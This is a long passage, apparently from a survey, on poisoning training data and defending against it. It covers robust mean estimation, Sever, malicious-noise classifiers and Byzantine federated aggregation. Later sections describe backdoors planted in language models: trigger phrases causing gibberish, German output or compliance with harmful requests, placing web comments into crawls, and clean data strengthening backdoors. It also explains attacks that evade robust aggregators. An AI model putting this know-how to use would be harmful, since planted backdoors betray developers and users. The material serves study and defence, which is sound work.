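The defender can also give each record a weight instead of removing it. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so she cannot concentrate on a few convenient records. She then has to solve

min over weights w of max over directions v of (variance of the weighted records along v).

Like the continuous zero-sum games that are hard to solve, this problem is not convex. Two sets of weights that each select a different tight cluster can both give a small variance, but the average of the two sets covers both clusters and gives a large variance.

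A local solution is enough to estimate the mean of poisoned data, whereas in the adversarial games discussed earlier it is hard to find and may be worthless. In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) prove that any approximate stationary point gives a near-optimal estimate of the mean, and that gradient descent finds one in a polynomial number of steps.

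Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, work out exactly how good a stationary point is. The largest variance there is at most

(1 − ε)²/(1 − 3ε)²

times the smallest value that any weights can achieve. This factor is 1.65 for ε = 0.1, 4 for ε = 0.2 and 49 for ε = 0.3. From ε = 1/3 on, some stationary points are arbitrarily bad.

The reason is much the same as for the filter. If the defender gives one record slightly more weight, the variance along v changes in proportion to that record's score, apart from a constant that is the same for all records. As long as the variance is far too large, the bad records have higher scores than the clean ones on average, so she can lower the variance by moving weight from bad records to clean ones. The weights can be stationary only when no such move would lower the variance.

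A one-dimensional example shows how the defence can fail when more than 1/3 of the records are planted. Suppose 60 clean records lie at 0 and 40 planted ones lie at a distant point R. The defender starts with weights that keep all 40 planted records but only 20 clean ones. The weighted mean is then two thirds of the way to R, so the clean records have the higher scores and look like the outliers. The planted records already have the maximum weight, and no small change to the weights lowers the variance.

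If the defender starts with equal weights, the mean is at 0.4R and the planted records have the higher scores, so she reduces their weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that a filter that starts this way works for any contamination share below one half.

Linear regression is less convenient, because the corresponding problem has arbitrarily bad stationary points however small ε is. The search can avoid them by following a substitute for the gradient, chosen so that the search can get stuck only at a good solution.

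### A game that the defender can solve

Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, treat the weighting problem as a repeated game, and solve it with almost the same rule that solves payoff tables. The defender has one option for each record. In every round, an imaginary opponent picks a direction v in which the weighted records have nearly the largest variance. Each record's loss is its score along v, τ_i, and the defender updates its weight by the formula

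new w_i = w_i × (1 − τ_i/(2ρ)),

where ρ is an upper limit on the scores. She then adjusts the weights so that they add up to 1 and respect the maximum. The algorithm plays both sides of this game, and at the end it returns the weights from the round with the smallest variance.

This works because the rule keeps the defender's regret small relative to the ideal weights, which are equal for all the clean records and zero for the bad ones, even though she doesn't know them. Let V be the largest variance of the clean records in any direction, and let A be the average, over all rounds, of the largest variance of her weighted records.

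Her average loss is at least 0.875A, because the opponent's direction is close to the worst one. The loss of the ideal weights is at most V plus the squared distance between the clean mean and her current weighted mean. By the link between a shift of the mean and the variance, the average of that squared distance is at most 12.5V + A/3 if ε is at most 0.1. The regret bound says that her average loss is at most 1.5 times the average loss of the ideal weights, plus a term that falls to V after enough rounds. Together,

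0.875A ≤ 1.5V + 1.5 × (12.5V + A/3) + V.

Solving for A gives A ≤ 57V, so the largest variance is at most 57V in at least one round. If V is of order 1, the weighted mean is then within order √ε of the true mean. The factor of 57 is too large for a useful practical guarantee, but it does not depend on the dimension or the attack. Hopkins and colleagues also reach the limit of one half for the contamination share with a variant of the filter.

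Robust statistics replaces the poisoning game with another zero-sum game, in which one player chooses weights and the other chooses directions. Both players can compute their best responses quickly. The worst direction for given weights is the top eigenvector, and the best weighting for a given direction puts the weight on the records with the lowest scores. This game does not depend on the real attacker's aims or costs.

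The game also has a structure that the hard continuous games lack. If the defender measured variance around a fixed centre instead of the weighted mean, her loss would be linear in the weights. If the opponent could also mix several directions, the loss would be linear in the opponent's choice too, and the minimax theorem would apply. The problem is non-convex only because the mean moves when the weights change.

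Hopkins and his co-authors use the fixed-centre game to connect the filter to the idea behind the Tukey median. They prove that if, in every direction, only a small share of the records lies far from some centre, then the records can be weighted to have a small variance around that centre. The converse also holds, with different constants. This equivalence turns a condition on each direction separately, like Tukey's, into one that a computer can handle with a few eigenvectors.

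### How fast the methods are

The proven bounds on computation vary widely. Cheng and colleagues first bounded gradient descent at n²d⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100,000 records (n) in 1,000 dimensions (d), that is 10^22 steps. Using a smoother version of the largest variance, they reduced the bound to nd³/ε, which is 10^15 steps when ε = 0.1. Both bounds are polynomial, but we can infer little from that about whether a method is practical.

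The filter of Hopkins and colleagues needs on the order of d rounds of about nd operations each, or 10^11 operations in all. Two faster algorithms need only about nd operations, or 10^8. Since the data consist of nd numbers, this is not much more work than reading them once. One of these algorithms, by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, reduces the problem to a small number of convex programs. In the other, by Dong, Hopkins and Li, the opponent chooses a weighted mixture of directions instead of a single one, so the defender can act against several clusters at once.

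### Tests on artificial and genetic data

Diakonikolas and colleagues report that a direct implementation of the filter from the 2016 theory often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too cautious. For their 2018 experiments, they adjusted the threshold until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of bad records. They also measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, because the planted records affect the median less.

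They first tested the filter on artificial normal data with 100 to 400 dimensions, 1,000 records per dimension and 10% of the records contaminated. Error grew with the dimension for the ordinary mean, the geometric median, a method that simply removes distant points and a method based on small random samples. The filter's error nearly matched that of the mean of the clean records alone. The method of Lai and his co-authors had the second-lowest error.

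The gap was wider in tests of estimating the covariance matrix, with up to 100 dimensions and 5% bad records. The filter added about 0.0001 to the clean sample's error, whereas the method of Lai and his co-authors added between 0.1 and 2.

These are strong results, but the planted records came from fairly simple distributions, not from an attacker trying to defeat the filter. The claim that the filter limits the damage of every attack rests on the proofs. The tested program used thresholds that its designers tuned by hand and by search, and it needed a rough estimate of ε.

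Diakonikolas and his co-authors then turned to a well-known genetic dataset of 1,387 Europeans. Plotting these people along the two main directions of genetic variation produces something that looks like a map of Europe. They added planted records to a 20-dimensional version of the data, and the map became unrecognisable. Removing distant points did not restore it, but the filter mostly did.

The filter also removed some real people's records, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey. A small group that really does differ from the majority can look the same to the filter as a small group of planted records.

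## How does a robust average become a robustly trained model?

Most defenders want a trained model rather than a mean, but training usually works by averaging. The *gradient* of a record's loss is the list of its slopes, one for each of the model's parameters w. In gradient descent, the defender averages the gradients of all the records and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

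new w = w − (step size) × (average of the gradients at w).

Planted records affect training only through this average, so a robust estimate of it limits what they can do at each step.

Suppose a model predicts y as w times x. Nine records have x = 1 and y = 2, so the right value of w is 2. An attacker adds a record with x = 10 and y = −20. If the loss is half the squared error, a record's gradient is x(wx − y). At w = 0, each clean record has a gradient of −2 and the attacker's record has a gradient of 200. The average is 18.2, so the first step of gradient descent moves w down, away from 2, and training ends at w ≈ −1.67. The median of the ten gradients is w − 2 for every w, so training with the median instead of the average ends at w = 2.

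### A robust average at every step

When a model has many parameters, taking the median of each coordinate runs into the errors of order ε√d described earlier. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, therefore apply the method of Lai and colleagues, which repeatedly halves the number of dimensions, to the gradients at every step. The estimate is never exact. They require its error at w to be at most

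a × r + b,

where r is the distance from w to the best parameters w*, and a and b are constants. Suppose the true loss is convex and its slope at distance r is at least τr. Training comes to rest where the estimated gradient is zero, and the true slope there is at most ar + b. So τr ≤ ar + b, and r is at most b/(τ − a) if a is smaller than τ. More contamination makes a larger, and once it reaches τ this bound is gone. In the experiments of Prasad and colleagues, the method stayed stuck at its starting point when contamination was high enough.

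Linear regression shows why the error grows with r. If y = w*·x + noise, a clean record's gradient is

(x·(w − w*)) x − noise × x.

Far from w*, the clean gradients are large and vary a lot, which makes planted ones harder to detect. The gradient also contains products of two inputs, so its variance depends on the inputs' fourth powers. Theorems on robust regression often assume limits on those fourth powers as well as on the variance.

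Prasad and colleagues tested the method on artificial regression data with 10% contamination. The planted records had very large inputs and y = 0, which drags the coefficients towards zero. The method's error stayed near 0.1 as the number of inputs per record grew, while the errors of five other methods rose. One of those five repeatedly drops the records that the current model fits worst. It has strong guarantees when the attacker can change only y, but in this test the attacker also chose the inputs.

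### Filtering after the fit

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter only after a model has finished training. The defender proceeds as follows.

1. Fit the model to all the remaining records with any ordinary training program.
2. Compute each record's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the resulting table, which is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
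4. Score the gradients along v and, if the total is too high, remove records with a random cut-off, as the filter does.
5. If this removed any records, go back to step 1. Otherwise, return the model.

At the fitted parameters, the average of all the gradients is about zero. If the clean gradients average g, the planted ones must therefore average −g(1 − ε)/ε. When the contamination share ε is 1%, the planted average is 99 times as large as the clean average and has the opposite sign, which greatly increases the variance. In the example with ten records, the clean gradients at w = −1.67 are −3.67 and the planted one is 33. Their scores are about 13 and 1,091, so a random cut-off removes only the planted record about 99% of the time, after which the next fit gives w = 2.

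Sever's guarantee requires that, at every permitted w, the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of the true gradient. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a point where the slope of the true loss is at most of order σ√ε, plus the training program's tolerance. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If the loss is convex and the permitted parameters lie within a radius R, the model's true loss is also within order σ√ε × R of the best possible.

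For particular models, the theorems can give weak guarantees or require a lot of data. With the usual losses for linear classifiers, they only guarantee an excess loss of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 for ε = 0.01. The theorem for linear regression gives an error of order √ε, but requires on the order of d⁵/ε² records. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) achieves nearly optimal error for regression under various assumptions about the data. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that a robust gradient estimate is enough for robust regression, though not necessarily for the best possible error.

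### Sever on spam and drug data

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that runs for a fixed number of rounds and removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring records in each. They compared it with defences that score records by other measures, such as loss or gradient length.

| Task | Planted records, relative to clean data | Error without poison | Error with Sever | Error with other methods |
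|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, share misclassified | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug design, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

Koh and colleagues had designed the spam attack to get past outlier rules, and 7.3% was Sever's worst result over all the versions tried. In the drug-design task, the model had to predict protein activity from 410 features, and the planted records pushed it towards predicting zero for everything. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they mainly removed good records. With 410 features and ε = 0.1, the regression theorem requires about 10^15 records, before constant factors. The training set had 3,084, far too few for the theorem to apply, so Sever's success here is evidence of how the method performs in practice.

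With 3% planted emails, Sever's error rose to 13.5%. Six of the 48 attacks caused the high errors. In these attacks, the first model classified some of the planted emails correctly, so they had a gradient of zero and a score near zero. After Sever removed other planted emails, the refitted model misclassified these and their scores jumped, but the program stopped after two rounds. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks. The researchers added that round after seeing the failures, and a defender who doesn't know the contamination share wouldn't know how many rounds to run. The tested program also used the true contamination share to decide how many records to remove.

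### What poisoning costs a classifier

A spam filter's owner cares about the share of emails the filter misclassifies. A bound on the loss controls this share only indirectly, so learning theorists have studied it directly. In their *malicious noise* model, each training example is clean with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the attacker chooses both the input and its label.

Kearns and Li's earlier limit, that an attacker with 9% of the data can force an error of 10%, applies only to classifiers that always give the same input the same label. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proves that a classifier that can randomise its labels can halve that error to 5%, and that no classifier can do better in general.

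Randomising also helps against the strong adversary, who replaces a share ε of the training data. Suppose one newsletter makes up 20% of a user's mail, and the adversary controls 10% of the training data. He can flip the label on half of the newsletter's copies, so the defender can't tell which label is genuine. If she picks one label for all the copies, she may be wrong about every one, which is 20% of the mail, whereas if she tosses a coin for each copy, she will be wrong about half of them on average. In general, a fixed classifier can't guarantee an error below 2ε. Blanc shows that a randomised one can reach 1.5ε, or ε if the defender knows the distribution of the clean inputs. When no single input makes up a large share of the data, a randomised classifier can be converted into a fixed one that is about as accurate.

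Choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the poisoned data achieves an error rate of at most 2ε. Suppose the adversary replaces 100 of 1,000 emails. The true classifier makes at most 100 mistakes on the poisoned set, so the best-fitting one does too. Those mistakes may all be on clean emails, and it may also misclassify the 100 clean emails that the adversary removed, for a total of 200 mistakes on the original 1,000. But finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the worst case.

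### Fast methods for linear classifiers

Fast methods need assumptions about the clean inputs to tolerate much malicious noise. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) reports that an early general analysis showed that, without such assumptions, a learner could tolerate a share of malicious examples of order e/d, where e is the target error and d is the number of features. For a target error of 10% and 1,000 features, that is about 0.01%, compared with the limit of 9% for fixed classifiers.

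*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) gives a polynomial-time method that tolerates a noise rate up to a fixed fraction of e, whatever d is. The method assumes the inputs follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction.

More recent methods tolerate a fixed share of malicious noise however small the target error is. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) does this for linear classifiers, and *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) does it for linear classifiers that depend on only a few features. The 2025 result assumes that the clean inputs come from a mixture of log-concave distributions and keep some distance from the boundary between the classes. It doesn't contradict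 the limit of Kearns and Li, because that limit allows for any distribution of inputs, including those where a few examples decide between two classifiers.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the filter to classification against the strong adversary. The method approximates the unknown classifier, whose labels are +1 and −1, by a polynomial. A polynomial can take very large values far from the origin, so a single planted record there could ruin the fit. The filter therefore removes records until every low-degree polynomial that is small on average under the clean distribution is also small on average over the remaining data.

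If p approximates the labels well, p² − 1 is close to zero on average for clean data. After filtering, its average over the remaining data is also small, so few of those records can have large values of p. The defender can then fit a polynomial with small absolute error and use it to label inputs. The resulting error is at most 2ε plus a slack s that she can choose. The method works for a wide range of input distributions, but she has to know the distribution of the clean inputs or have clean, unlabelled examples from it.

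In September 2026, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues used randomised classifiers to reduce the error to ε + s (*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*). Their algorithm plays a repeated game over candidate classifiers and keeps its regret small relative to the true classifier, which it never observes. In the regret argument for the filter, the unknown ideal weights played the same role as the true classifier does here.

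For a single linear classifier, this method takes about d^(1/s²) steps, ignoring logarithms and constants, where d is the number of features and s is the slack. This is polynomial in d for any fixed slack, but with 1,000 features and a slack of 0.1 it comes to 1,000^100 = 10^300 steps, which is too many to run.

### When most of the data is planted

The 2025 work of Klivans and colleagues also covers *heavy contamination*, in which the attacker adds enough examples to make the dataset Q times its clean size. Apart from the slack, the error bound in this setting is Q times the lowest error rate that any classifier in the chosen class achieves on the whole dataset.

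For example, suppose there are 1,000 clean emails and 3,000 planted ones, so Q = 4. If some linear classifier labels all but 50 of the 4,000 correctly, the bound is 4 × 50/4,000, or 5%. This protects a defender whose data is badly skewed but mostly labelled consistently. If the planted emails all carry the opposite labels, the classifier that agrees with them is wrong about the 1,000 clean ones, and the bound can reach 100%. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that an attacker with half the data can make the truth impossible to identify.

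Fast methods for heavy contamination also need a stronger kind of approximation, in which one polynomial lies just below the classifier and another just above it. Some families of classifiers then need a number of examples exponential in d, although they can be learned from far fewer under ordinary contamination.

### When some of the machines are hostile

In *federated learning*, many machines train a shared model while each keeps its own data. In each round, every machine computes an update from its data, and a central server averages the updates. Computer scientists call a machine *Byzantine* if it may send anything. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker who owns such a machine has unusual power over its data, labels and updates, although he controls only a small part of the dataset. Without a defence, one Byzantine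 machine can corrupt the entire training process, according to *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025).

The server can use the coordinate-wise median of the updates instead of their average. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, defines two other common rules, for n machines of which f may be hostile:

- The trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
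- Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses only the update with the lowest score.

If five machines send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 50, the average is 10.94. With f = 1, the median is 1.2, the trimmed mean is 1.23 and Krum picks 1.1.

These rules work well against a value like 50, but an attacker can send a less conspicuous value. Suppose 40 honest and 10 hostile machines train a model with 1,000 parameters. For each parameter, the honest updates average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, which is large because each machine has little data. The hostile machines all send −0.9, one standard deviation below the honest average. About one honest value in six is even lower, so −0.9 looks ordinary. But the average of all 50 updates falls to −0.1 and the median to about −0.22, so every parameter tends to move the wrong way.

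Krum fails too. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2,000, the same as between an honest and a hostile one. The hostile updates are identical, so each has nine neighbours at distance zero and a score of about 29 × 2,000 = 58,000. An honest update scores about 38 × 2,000 = 76,000, so Krum picks a hostile one. Malkani lists this kind of attack as A Little Is Enough.

The filter would detect the hostile group because the group's updates raise the variance along the diagonal to about 160, whereas 40 honest updates would by chance reach only about 36 in their highest-variance direction. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds that also favour the filter. If the model has d parameters, each machine has n records and a share ε of the machines is hostile, the bounds on the error that remains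 in the gradient grow with ε like ε√d/√n for the median, εd/√n for the trimmed mean and √ε/√n for the filter. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the factors in front of 1/√n are 100, 100,000 and 0.32. These are upper limits, so the median and the trimmed mean may do better in practice.

### Honest machines that differ

All these rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. If five honest hospitals send 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the average is 0.4 but the median is 0, so the median ignores two hospitals even though nobody is attacking. According to Malkani, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that median rules favour groups of similar participants, and Allouah and colleagues proved that differences between participants' data lower the effective breakdown point well below one half.

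One remedy is to average the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, but with six hospitals this leaves only three groups. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* describes another remedy, which first mixes each update with its nearest neighbours. This improved convergence in experiments.

Malkani tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each spread over four or six real hospitals or regions. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers, so it can't tolerate even one attacker among four hospitals. In a group of four, the trimmed mean with f = 1 averages only the two middle values, which makes it the same as the median.

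Weighting each hospital by its number of records caused a different failure. In the skin-image dataset, one hospital holds 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median is always that hospital's update. When that hospital attacked, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points under rules that depend on weights, but by only 2.3 to 3.8 points under rules that count each hospital equally. Losing the hospital's honest data, which no aggregation rule can restore, lowered accuracy under the equal-count rules by another 7.5 to 10.4 points.

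The unweighted rules also tended to discount whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data this was the smallest hospital, but in the other two datasets the larger hospitals tended to lose influence.

These figures are of little use for judging small coordinated deviations, because Malkani left that attack out of the damage averages. The attack's standard formula is also harmless when only one of four or six hospitals is an attacker, because the attacker then sends the exact average of all the updates. Malkani therefore had to add a version with a fixed deviation.

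Privacy protections can rule out robust aggregation. Federated systems often use *secure aggregation*, which uses cryptography to hide each machine's update from the server. Goldblum and colleagues note that the server then can't screen the updates for corruption.

### Where the guarantees stop for neural networks

Sever's main theorem allows losses that aren't convex, so in principle it covers neural networks. But Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever only on ridge regression and support vector machines, which both have convex losses. Malkani's models were also linear, including the one for skin images, which used features from a frozen network.

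The theorem's conditions are hard to meet for a large network. Ensuring them takes on the order of d/(σ²ε) records, which is 10 billion for a network with 100 million parameters, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. The clean gradients must also have limited variance in every direction, at every parameter setting that training might reach. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that real data often has a few directions of very large variance. A filter may then remove genuine records that lie along those directions, much as it removed real people from the genetic data.

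Gradients also change as the network learns. A record with no influence at one setting of the parameters may have a lot at another, as the hidden spam emails did. So a defender who filters gradients only once, early in training, has no guarantee about later steps.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem for non-convex losses guarantees only a point where the true loss is nearly flat, and the model at that point can be useless. Suppose the small network used earlier, with output max(0, au) + max(0, bu), receives only positive inputs u, and the correct output is u. If a and b are both negative, the network outputs 0 for every input, and small changes to a or b make no difference. Every record then has a gradient of zero, so Sever finds no outliers and returns this model, which satisfies the guarantee.

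An attacker can also create places where training gets stuck. Near a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For the loss x² − y², training near (0, 0) should move away along y, where the slope has size 2|y|. An attacker who can shift the robust gradient estimate by 0.1 can reverse its direction along y wherever |y| is below 0.05, and training then moves back towards the saddle point. Yin and colleagues call this a saddle point attack. Their algorithm escapes by making repeated random jumps, larger than those in ordinary training, and checking how far the parameters then travel.

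If the gradient estimate is off by at most Δ, the algorithm provably reaches a point where the slope is of order Δ and the loss does not curve down sharply in any direction. This point is an approximate local minimum, where the loss may still be much higher than at the global minimum. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using such estimates can guarantee a slope below Δ/2.

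## Which attacks does a limit on the corrupted share not stop?

A robustly trained model can meet every guarantee described so far and still do what an attacker wants, because these guarantees limit its average error on clean data. Suppose inputs come in several kinds, and kind k makes up a share p_k of all inputs and has an error rate of e_k. Then

average error = Σ_k p_k e_k.

A model can have a low average error and still fail on every input of a rare kind. If that kind makes up 0.1% of use, the model loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. With ε = 1%, the bound of 2ε for fixed classifiers allows an average error of 2%, so the model could misclassify every message from a company that sends no more than 2% of the mail. An input that never occurs in clean data has a share of zero, so the model's answer to it doesn't affect the average.

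An attacker can use this against Sever, the method that filters gradients after training. In a regression example, the model predicts y as w·x + ut, where the feature t is 0 in every clean record. The attacker copies some clean records, sets t to 1 and adds 5 to y in each copy, and plants enough copies to make up 1% of the data. The best fit leaves w practically unchanged and sets u to 5, because the clean records don't constrain u. The planted records then fit as well as the clean ones, so their gradients don't stand out and Sever removes nothing. The model works normally on clean data but is off by 5 whenever t is 1. Sever's theorem still holds, because it concerns the loss on clean data.

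If the clean data vary in every direction, a robust method can limit the error in the weights, which also limits the harm on any single input. But this limit is much weaker than the limit on the average error. Suppose there are 1,000 features with variance 1, and the vector of estimated weights is 0.1 away from the true one. A typical prediction is off by about 0.1, but the prediction for an input of ordinary length, about 31.6, that points in the same direction as the error in the weights is off by about 3.16.

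### One target, a trigger, or clean training data

In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker wants the wrong answer for a few particular inputs, which he doesn't need to alter. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system transcribes one person saying one digit. A common method against image classifiers is the feature collision. Before a network chooses a label for an image x, it turns the image into a list of numbers f(x), its *features*. The attacker has a target image x_t and an ordinary image x_b from the class that he wants x_t to end up in. He looks for the image x that minimises

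‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

The first term brings the planted image's features close to the target's. The second keeps the image looking like x_b, so anyone who checks its label will find it correct. A network trained on such images tends to put x_t in the class of x_b. The method works best when the victim starts from a public network, because the attacker can then compute f. It is unreliable when the attacker doesn't know the design of the victim's network.

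A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as t = 1 in the regression example. The attacker must first influence the training data, and a later input must contain the trigger. In an evasion attack, the training data is clean, so ε is zero and a robust estimate has nothing to correct.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Large language models train on text from the public web, where anybody can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much of this text an attacker needs to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing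 budget efficiently. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount.

The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger. They measured *perplexity*, which is high when the next token is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. They saw no successful attacks with 100.

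The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. If success depended on the poisoned share of the data, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many documents as the smallest. The number needed may still grow somewhat with model size, because it lies between 100 and 250 for each model, and a doubling from the smallest to the largest would not have been detected.

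Souly and colleagues got similar results in experiments that took less compute. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a trigger that switches the output from English to German. With poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. They also fine-tuned the assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

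Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also planted only a narrow range of behaviours, and note that more complex ones might require more data.

### A fixed number is a shrinking share

If an attack takes a fixed number N of documents and the training set has n, the contamination share ε = N/n approaches zero as n grows, and so does an error bound of order √ε. For the model with 13 billion parameters, √ε is about 0.0013. The backdoor works as well as before when datasets grow, but a defender who relied on this bound would conclude that poisoning becomes less of a problem. The bound holds for clean text, where the trigger doesn't occur, but it doesn't help against an attacker who only cares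 about text that contains the trigger.

The corrupted share is a better guide to average quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and the exponent a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

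Halder and colleagues also prove that in the simplest case, where the loss is a smooth function with a well-defined minimum, a corrupted share ε moves the parameters by an amount of order ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only by order ε², so halving the corrupted share cuts the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so the simplest case does not fully describe real training, and they suggest that heavy-tailed data may be the reason. They did not measure backdoors, and their results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, because the same poisoned documents can do almost no damage on average and still determine how a model responds to a trigger.

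### What happened when others followed up

An attacker who publishes text on the web can't be sure that it will reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often public comments would get through by simulating them on stored copies of web pages. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the usual quality filters. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page. To place 250 documents, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Advertisements almost never got through, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers store.

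In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models with up to 4 billion parameters, then put the models through three stages of clean training. They used a backdoor that triggers a more complex behaviour than gibberish. It survived the clean training, and the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard benchmarks. When the researchers reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the behaviour appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents may not be enough for every behaviour an attacker might want.

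Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, and that the number needed depends on the behaviour. In 161 runs with another complex behaviour, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, and that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, without a trigger, and found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning, with under 15% of the effect remaining at 709 million parameters and about 40% at 65 million. The trigger may explain part of the difference. Clean examples can correct a preference that affects ordinary answers, but they do little to change the model's response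 to an input that never occurs in them. In the regression example, the gradient with respect to u is zero on every clean record, so further training on them would leave u at 5.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a poisoning attack. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, and it never answered in German, even after longer training.

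The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This reduced the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%. The fine-tuned copy now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt mentioned another name or no name.

When every example has both the number task and the name Michael, training can attribute the tendency towards German to either. It mostly attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The clean lists rule this out, because they have the same task without the tendency, and that leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

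L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the close match with 72% is not evidence for the formula. Its predictions about the general pattern are more useful. For example, unrelated clean data (q = 0) should not help the backdoor, and the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

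The effect isn't limited to language models. Researchers trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 digits with a white patch in the corner, all falsely labelled as 7. It then gave that label to 9.8% of patched digits that weren't 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

The models were small, and the experiments involved only fine-tuning, except for the one on the digit classifier. Clean data did not always help the attacker. In the German experiment, the attacker needed about 500 poisoned examples however much clean data there was, and extreme dilution weakened the backdoor again. Still, the same poisoned share worked in a large dataset and failed in a small one, so a defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could find nothing wrong.

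### Looking for the trigger in the network's features

A patched image may look ordinary as a list of pixels, but a network with a backdoor has learned to respond to the patch, so patched images may stand out in the network's features. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry (2018) based a defence on this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*.

1. Train a network on the poisoned data.
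2. For each label, collect the features of all training images that carry it, and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its centred features along v.
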